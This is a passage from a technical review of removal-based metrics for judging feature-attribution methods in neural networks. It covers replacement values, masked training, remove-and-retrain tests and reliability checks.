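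The best and worst orderings are hard to find. An exact search has to try all N! orderings, which is 479 million for a text of only 12 words. Edin and colleagues also offer a beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising. This takes about BN² runs of the model, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With B = 5, a 100-word text took about a minute on a high-end graphics card, and a 512-token text took about ten. A beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that the news models rely on words that matter only in combination, which a narrow search would miss.

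Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. Edin and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if half of all pairs have switched places. For attribution methods, the correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.81 and 0.99 on the longer texts. For models, it fell as low as 0.43 on sufficiency and 0.25 on comprehensiveness; a correlation of 0.25 means that roughly three pairs in eight switched. The methods' rankings changed little because, for a single model and input, rescaling can't change which ordering of features scores higher. Averages over many inputs can still change slightly because each input has its own limits. Edin and colleagues therefore think that someone comparing methods on one model can skip the normalisation.

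A normalised score of 1 means that no other ordering would have done better on the test. The search for this upper limit also produces an ordering, which by construction no attribution method can beat. Hase and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring sets of words and proposed using them as explanations. Their search beat LIME and integrated gradients in almost every comparison. Even a crude version, which tried random sets of words and picked the best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine comparisons out of ten. Whether the highest-scoring attributions are the right ones depends on what a fall in the output means.

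### From a large drop to a correct attribution

Concluding that an attribution is right because it did well on a removal test takes three premises:

1. Removing an important feature lowers the output more than removing an unimportant one.
2. The output falls because the model has lost the information in that feature.
3. The replacement value is neutral, so it adds no evidence for or against any answer.

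The premise about importance is mostly a choice of definition. It needs some care when features can substitute for each other, as in the "or" model, where the output drops only when the second feature of a pair is removed, whichever feature that is. An evaluator can accept this as long as readers know what the test measures.

The premises about lost information and neutral replacements are factual claims about how a particular network behaves, and they can be false. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an evaluator restores an oval region of pixels to a plain grey canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred image partly to avoid such sharp edges and partly because every method scored higher that way, though higher scores are not evidence that blurring is neutral. For deletion, they used a constant colour because a good classifier could still infer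 the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

An evaluator can see when an altered photograph of a street has come to resemble a balloon. But nobody knows which marks in a retinal photograph the network uses to tell a man's eye from a woman's, so an evaluator can't tell by looking whether a grey square resembles one of them.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with dozens of squares of noise in it, or a sentence with half its words blanked out, is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the network was trained on. The usual objection to removing features is therefore that the output may fall because the input has become strange rather than because the network has lost information. Hase and colleagues trace the clearest version of this objection to the designers of ROAR, a test that retrains the model after removing features.

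They don't think the argument works as stated. If somebody replaces some words in the input to a single finished model and the prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but that would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues raise another objection. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to treat words as evidence. But the model has learned nothing about inputs far from the training data, and its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues call the resulting attributions "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

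Their example is a model that judges whether a single word is positive or negative. To remove the word, an evaluator replaces it with a mask token, which never appeared in the model's training for this task. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for a lone mask. Suppose the model from one training run gives the mask a 90% chance of being positive, and the model from another run gives it 10%. If both give "excellent" a 95% chance, removing the word lowers the output by 0.05 in the first and by 0.85 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about "excellent".

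This seems like the better argument because it is consistent with the measured drop being real. Someone who only wants to know how the finished model responds to a mask token can take the number literally. But the number doesn't measure lost information, which it must do for the removal test to work.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether the choice of replacement matters by removing random words from sentences in five ways and measuring the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same words each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement. Using the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the missing words, reduced accuracy the least. Setting the words' internal representations to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 percentage points more than the mask token did. Averaging over plausible substitute words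 was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. At most one of these replacements can be neutral, and the experiment doesn't show that any of them is.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

The choice of replacement value affects some attribution methods' scores more than others, so it can change how the methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens even for a linear model f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ + b.

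Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so any method that ranks features by wᵢxᵢ gets the best deletion score, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. If the evaluator instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average. This change depends only on the weight, which is the plain gradient. In the investment model from earlier, zeroing the two investments lowers the total by 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the first matters more. Adding an average of 50 cents to each changes the total by about 0.53 and 5 dollars, so the second matters more under this test.

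(Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient gets the best deletion score under this noise. Their proof seems to miss a sign. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight *raises* the output, so the lowest score actually goes to the gradient's ranking in reverse. The main point survives, because the best ranking still changes with the replacement.)

Replacing xᵢ with a fixed value bᵢ lowers the output of a linear model by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. This is exactly the score that integrated gradients assigns with b as its baseline. It is also the SHAP score if b is the average of the data and the features are independent. So on a linear model, the test favours whichever method uses the same replacement value as the test. Methods that do worse also describe the model correctly, but they compare the input with a different value.

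Real networks behave similarly. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. Their replacements included black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement, and they warn that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method. Other researchers had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion to get a more stable score, but this did not solve the problem.

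Insertion alone gave much more stable rankings on this network, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of the replacement, so it mostly rewards the heatmap that restores something recognisable to the network soonest. Deletion begins with the real photograph, and most of its score comes from images close to that photograph.

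*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already recommended deletion over insertion for this reason. It also found that the two metrics can disagree. Making the heatmaps from its own method finer improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

A good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried did both, and those that removed more information made the images less like the training images. Several weren't even neutral, because ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the replacement.

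Using a generative model to fill the gap with realistic scenery creates a different problem. For example, a classifier might recognise huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution might correctly rank the snow first. When the evaluator deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the picture, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the correct attribution gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues also give an example in which two very different sets of missing pixels led to nearly the same reconstruction, so both would have received similar deletion scores.

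They conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image. Their proposal is to generate an image for which all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns frequencies into an image. The strengths of the frequencies, r, come from the dataset average, which makes the image look somewhat natural. The search adjusts only their phases, φ. If the activations reach zero, the last layer's output depends only on its fixed biases. The resulting images look very different across networks, which fits the idea that each network has its own version of an empty image.

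This replacement removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. That is encouraging, but Picard and colleagues didn't test whether it ranks attribution methods correctly in a case where the right ranking is known. The argument for it also has a gap, because zero activations only mean that the generated image as a whole contains nothing the network responds to. Deletion pastes pieces of that image into a photograph, and a nonlinear network may respond differently to the mixture.

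### Training the model to accept missing features

All of this assumes that the network was never trained on inputs with missing features, but its developers can train it on them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with a random 50 to 95% of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points.

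The removal scores also changed a lot. With sets of words picked by the random search, comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points. Sufficiency changed most on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the search could find sets of at most half the words that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. For the specially trained model, even the best sets it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. Hase and colleagues infer that strange inputs make the metrics easy to satisfy, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes the model's response to one extreme when the model hasn't been trained on such inputs.

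Edin and colleagues list the study by Hase and colleagues among those that wrongly compare AOPC between models. The criticism would apply if Hase and colleagues had concluded that attributions are less faithful for the specially trained models, but they warned against that conclusion. A search for the best score estimates the upper limit on AOPC itself, so it is better to read the result as showing that the limits changed.

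Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the idea further for RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. In each batch of training examples, they left half of the texts unmasked and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. On 16 datasets this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, although training took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed on two artificial tasks.

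Madsen and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned to handle masks. When every word is masked, the only information left is the length of the text, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that with ordinary training but matched it with masked training. In a statistical test on the model's internal activations, masked texts also consistently came out as in distribution only after masked training, with a few exceptions when every word was masked. Passing such a test can't prove that the inputs are familiar, as they acknowledge, but earlier removal studies had not checked at all.

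Madsen and colleagues used this model to measure how much faster accuracy fell when they masked words in order of attribution than when they masked words at random. On film reviews, attributions computed by masking one word at a time scored 51.6, integrated gradients scored 31.8, and gradient times input scored −3.7, which is worse than random. A search for the most damaging order scored 56.4. The methods that mask words scored highest, as expected, since the test masks words too. The researchers believe that masked training also makes attributions more faithful, but they couldn't test this directly because, by their own argument, the score is meaningless for the ordinary model.

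Madsen has since applied the approach to a much larger model at the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split faithfulness into two conditions, both relative to a stated set of alterations to the input:

- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts what each alteration will do. If Δℓ is the actual change in the model's output and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ for some tolerance ξ.
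- **Validity.** The alterations are ones that the model met in training.

Requiring a replacement value to be valid is less vague than requiring it to be neutral, and a developer can meet that requirement through training. The company trained its language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to fill in masked tokens, varying the share of masked tokens from none to all, so a mask represents missing information for this model. Most language models are trained to predict the next word, without mask tokens, so they haven't learned to treat a blanked-out word as missing information.

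Attribution scores may not match the changes in output even when the model has seen inputs with features removed in training. Suppose a model trained on every combination of x₁ and x₂ outputs 1 if either is present. Removing one feature changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If each feature gets a score of a, and the scores are added to predict the effect of removing both, the errors are a for a single removal and 1 − 2a for the double one. The largest error is smallest when a = ⅓, and no pair of scores can predict all three removals with every error below ⅓. Removal metrics use only the order of the scores, so they check only loosely whether the scores match the changes in output.

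Inputs can easily become invalid, even when the baseline is a mask that the model saw in training. Steerling-8B's input attributions come from integrated gradients, which follow a line from the mask's internal representation to that of the actual word. The model trained on both endpoints but not on the blends between them, such as a token that is 40% "excellent" and 60% mask. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues nevertheless describe the line as a path of states that the model trained on.

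Training on masked inputs also changes which features a model uses. The model f = x₁ from the last section ignores a second input x₂ that always equals x₁. If training masks x₁ half the time, a model that ignores x₂ has to guess whenever x₁ is missing, so training pushes it to use x₂ as well. Afterwards, masking x₁ alone may not change the output. The removal test would then describe the new model correctly but not the old one, even though both give identical answers on ordinary inputs.

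Training a model on masked inputs with the original labels also changes what removal means, because the model learns to predict the label from whatever remains visible. The drop after masking a word then measures how much worse the prediction gets without that word. This is close to what conditional Shapley values measure, so suppressors still get credit.

None of this is a problem for developers who train the model with masks and then deploy it, because they test the same model that people use. Someone who has only a finished network, such as the one that analyzes retinal images, can fine-tune a copy on images with missing patches. But the removal scores, and any conclusions about which parts of the retina matter, would then apply to the copy rather than the original network.

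## Removing features and retraining the model

Masked training teaches a model to handle missing features before anyone tests its attributions. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) instead removes the features first and then trains a new model on what remains. This test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), answers the out-of-distribution objection because the new model has seen thousands of images with missing pixels.

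### The ROAR test and its result

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better attribution method. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. They ran the test with the classifier ResNet-50 on three photo datasets (ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101), removing 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

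With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 0.5%, while a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from a lack of information about the label.

The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then take the average square and the variance, respectively.

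| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Three popular methods did worse than chance, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than chance when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients without squaring them, also did worse than chance.

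Many researchers have since adopted the test. Sarpong and Commey call it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria", and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a steep fall in ROAR accuracy as evidence for a new method. But later work has found several ways a correct attribution can score worse than a random one.

### The retrained network is not the one being explained

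Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information.

Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. For the worst possible attribution, they ranked the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good, but when they retrained it, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone. They counted this as a success for ROAR.

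However, their formula adds one shared random disturbance, at varying strengths, to all 16 features. That makes the 12 uninformative features suppressors, and the fitted linear model would use them to cancel the disturbance in the other four. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel the disturbance by combining the four informative features. So the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features, and ROAR correctly showed that they aren't needed to make predictions from this data.

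Redundant features cause a similar problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both always equal the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₃ is a coin toss. The model is f = x₁, so the correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. The table shows the best accuracy a retrained model could reach.

| Order of removal | One feature removed | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 100% | 100% |
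| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 100% | 50% |
| Random for each example | 100% | 83% |

The first order is consistent with the correct attribution, but it does worse than random. The order that starts with x₂, which the model ignores, scores best. Without retraining, removing x₁ would immediately lower the accuracy to 50%.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so many are near-copies of each other. Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect this redundancy by removing several fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy disappeared. But Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that if any one of several pixels is enough to tell two images apart, accuracy falls only after all of them are removed. ROAR then can't distinguish between attributions that rank those pixels differently.

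Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to fix this problem for text. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution correctly picks out "great" and that word is removed, a retrained model can still use "liked". Their version, Recursive ROAR, removes a tenth of the words, retrains, computes new attributions from the retrained model, and repeats. In the earlier example with two copies, the second round would find and remove x₂. On a collection of medical records with many redundancies, the gradient method beat random removal only in the recursive version.

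Recomputing the attributions after each retraining fixes the penalty for redundancy, but after the first round the attributions describe new models. A good score suggests that the method works on models of this kind, but doesn't show that the original attribution was right.

### The shape of the removed region

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR paints over the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then infer the class from the position of the painted area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

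They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information that the remaining pixels add about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third would offset the second, but it is zero when the mask is visible in the altered image, as it nearly always is if every removed pixel has the same colour.

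The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four nearest and 1/12 for the four diagonal. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little noise to stop a network from recognising the averages.

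With this filling, retraining hardly changed how eight attribution methods ranked. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the filling was a constant colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

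Rong and colleagues also found that the two orders of removal produced much more similar rankings. The correlation between the rankings was −0.01 with a constant colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. This is good evidence that the leak had been distorting the rankings, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is correct, since two tests can agree because they share a bias. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones.

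Another way to prevent the leak is to train on random masks, which contain no information about the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used a model trained this way to detect explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of features. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the original model on random masks. In its experiments, this ranked attribution methods and deliberately damaged versions of them more accurately than earlier metrics did. Recursive ROAR still has the leak, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that the leak caused erratic results in their comparison with masked training.

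### Pixels with negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies another distortion. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the pixels with the most negative scores remain until last. These are often highly relevant, because they count as evidence for a different class.

For example, the long stroke of a 7 might raise a handwritten-digit network's raw score for "7" by 1 and its raw score for "1" by 2. If both scores start at 0, the probability of "7" falls from 50% to 27%, so the stroke gets a negative attribution for "7" even though it raised the raw score. ROAR leaves the stroke in pictures of 7s but removes it from pictures of 1s, where its attribution is positive. A retrained network can then use the stroke as a sure sign of a 7. Cai and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions,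 that removal makes such shared features more informative.

They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, a test they call KEAR. Unlike in ROAR, high accuracy after retraining is a good result for the attribution method. The table compares the two tests when 90% of the pixels are missing, using accuracies from the longer 2025 version of the paper. STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

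| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ROAR (low is good) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, KEAR (high is good) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

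All three methods do worse than random on ROAR and better than random on KEAR. The 10% of pixels with the lowest integrated-gradients scores were enough for 97% accuracy on the digits, so these pixels were not irrelevant.

The sign also helps explain the original result, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad discard it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores of the simpler methods made them only slightly better than random. They had also tried keeping the top pixels, but dismissed that test because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. On ImageNet, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave 70.4% accuracy for integrated gradients, 63.6% for random pixels and 53.4% for VarGrad, which was the best method on ROAR.

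Cai and colleagues regard KEAR as more trustworthy partly because it ranks integrated gradients first, as they expected from the theory behind that method. This is weak support, because they are judging the test by whether it gives the answer they wanted. They also filled in the missing pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give that method an advantage. The fill value was still constant, so the mask could reveal the class. In KEAR, this leak raises the scores of attributions instead of lowering them.

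KAFT-C, a variant of KEAR, is more likely to measure what the original network uses. It freezes every layer except the last and retrains the last layer on a tenth of the data, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. In the example with two copies, KEAR gives 100% whether an attribution keeps x₁ or x₂. If the frozen layers respond only to x₁, as they would for f = x₁, KAFT-C gives 100% for keeping x₁ and 50% for keeping x₂.

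Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C with a test that removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on Swin, a network with a different design. A version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both networks. The poor result on Swin contradicted the researchers' expectations, which is some evidence that the test does more than confirm what they already believed.

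### Blurring improves the score

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested whether attributions can score better on ROAR without containing more information about the model. They blurred the attribution maps, which can't add such information because blurring uses neither the model nor the image. A standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so hiding the mask, as ROAD does, doesn't solve this problem.

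Removing a solid patch from an image seems to destroy more information than removing scattered pixels. On a collection of bird photographs, covering half of each image with a randomly placed rectangle reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, while removing half of the pixels at random left it at 71%. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model. This may partly explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

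### What a retraining score measures

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, give the measured quantity a suitable name, predictive power. If A(x) is the set of pixels that remain in image x, then

$$\mathrm{PredPower}(A) = \sup_{g}\; P\big[g(x^{A(x)}) = y\big]$$

where g ranges over all networks of the chosen design and y is the correct label. The original network appears only indirectly, through its influence on which pixels remain. Full retraining therefore measures information in the data, including any information in the shape of the mask.

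Song and colleagues prove that an attribution method can score well on ROAR without providing any information about the model. In their example, the label equals x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. One attribution method correctly identifies whichever feature the model relies on, and another always selects x₁. The second gets the better ROAR score, even though its output is the same for every model.

KAFT-C measures a mixture of the two, because the frozen layers limit the new classifier to information that the original network extracts. ROAD involves no retraining, so it measures how the original network responds, but its scores still depend on how the removed pixels are filled in and how scattered they are.

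For the retina network, a retraining score would be more useful for learning about eyes than for checking a heatmap. If a new network could predict a patient's sex from one small region, that region would contain information about sex, whether or not the original network used it. The researcher would have to keep the same region in every photograph, so that the region's shape or position couldn't reveal the patient's sex.

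## Whether the removal metrics are reliable

A removal metric, like any measuring instrument, is reliable if its results are consistent and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Validity matters more, but reliability is easier to check, because checking a removal metric's validity directly would require attributions that researchers already know to be correct.

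### Agreement between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists often ask several raters to assess the same people and check how far the raters agree. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores on that image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

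$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often call anything below 0.65 unreliable. With only two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the first method wins, so α reaches 0.65 when the same method wins on about 90% of images.

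The experiment used a small classifier, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The highest α was 0.48, for replacing the 100 highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, it fell to 0.37. When random colours were used instead, α was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it. But the averages over all 10,000 images were very precise, so a paper can report a clear winner even though nobody could say with confidence which method will do best on a single image, such as the one scan a doctor usually has to interpret.

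Low agreement doesn't prove that the metric is flawed. Psychologists' raters all assess the same people, but each image has its own heatmaps, and a method may be more accurate on some images than on others. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of the model, the attribution method and the metric. They tested one network and presented the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

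A more damaging result came when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. The edge detector was among the methods with the best scores, and gradient times input came last, although it had done best with the same replacement when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first. Reasonable criteria can rank attributions differently, as Shanklin and colleagues proved, but an edge detector should not score well, because it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and repainting those areas in the average colour removes little information.

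*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training classifiers differently so that the rankings become more consistent. This might help with reliability, but if a metric favours edge detectors, it would still favour them, only more consistently.

### Random and dummy heatmaps

Although researchers don't have attributions they know to be correct, they can easily make some that ignore the model. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real attribution methods with three dummies: random noise, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third. None of the six faithfulness metrics they tested consistently gave all three dummies a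 bad rank. One metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

Their results also show that a stable metric can be wrong. Selectivity, which they consider equivalent to the procedure of Samek and colleagues, ranked the methods in much the same order whether the replacement was black, white or random, with correlations above 0.85. No other faithfulness metric was as stable, but selectivity gave random heatmaps a good rank on ResNet-50.

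The random map is the fairest of these controls because there is no reason for random noise to score well on a valid metric. A blob in the centre will often land on the object, as in the pointing game, so it may cover the pixels that the model uses and deserve a decent score. The same is true of edges.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) measured how well removal metrics separate real attributions from random ones. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then took the gap between the real methods' average score and the random map's score. They also proposed a metric that uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the highest-scoring patches as the classifier's second choice of label, and counts a success only if the classifier switches to that label.

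| How the metric alters the pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Uses the channel average | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repaints them as another class | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The new metric separated the real methods from noise best on these three networks. On a fourth, a vision transformer, it did about as well as blurring and averaging.

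This is good evidence against some of the older metrics, especially the channel average, but weaker evidence for the new one. Cohen and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion repaints scattered pixels poorly, so the new metric may favour compact maps whether or not they are accurate. The metric also gives each success a weight. This depends on how much of the method's map for the new label, computed after the repainting, falls inside the repainted area or where the method's map for that label already pointed before it. The central blob would always get full weight, because it is the same before and after the repainting. The experiment couldn't reveal this because the only dummy it included was random noise.

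Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between the map that their metric selected and the one that an older metric selected. People overwhelmingly chose the new metric's map. This is evidence of plausibility, and repeating the study with the retina network would not be useful.

Beating a random order is also weak evidence that an attribution is correct, because a wrong attribution can do it too. For the linear model f₂ from the section on removing features, the attribution that wrongly swaps the top two features scored 0.775 on comprehensiveness, while a random order would average 0.625. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) presents beating a random order, in deletion and insertion tests with 30 series of sales figures, as its strongest evidence that its attributions reflect the model.

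### Seven methods on breast MRI scans

Whether a method beats random can depend on the replacement value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. A transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them using a mechanism called attention, so an evaluator can remove a patch by blocking attention to it, without replacing its pixels.

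The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for three of the methods and a random order. Grad-CAM uses gradients to highlight the regions where a layer's activity supports the chosen class. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Gradient attention rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

| Method | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention blocked |
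|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With only black patches, none of these methods appears much better than chance, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse, but with attention blocked, all three are clearly better than chance. The black patches were ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think that such unusual input obscured the differences between methods.

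They prefer blocking attention, partly because it separates the methods more. That reason is weak on its own, since a metric can separate methods and still rank them wrongly. But they also point out that blocking attention doesn't introduce any strange intensities, and Hase and colleagues had found it to be one of the least disruptive ways to remove words from text.

The class that a map explains also affected the verdict. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each diagnosis, while a plain attention map is the same for all of them. With attention blocked, Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.336 easily beat the 0.407 of the last layer's attention map. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, and its score worsened to 0.475, not far from random. So part of its advantage came from knowing which diagnosis the test would measure. (The averaged version also handled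 negative gradients differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Poolpol and colleagues note that the result can also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the evaluator measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one, though they didn't vary either. The choice of class could matter a lot here, because the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans.

### The case for maximising the score

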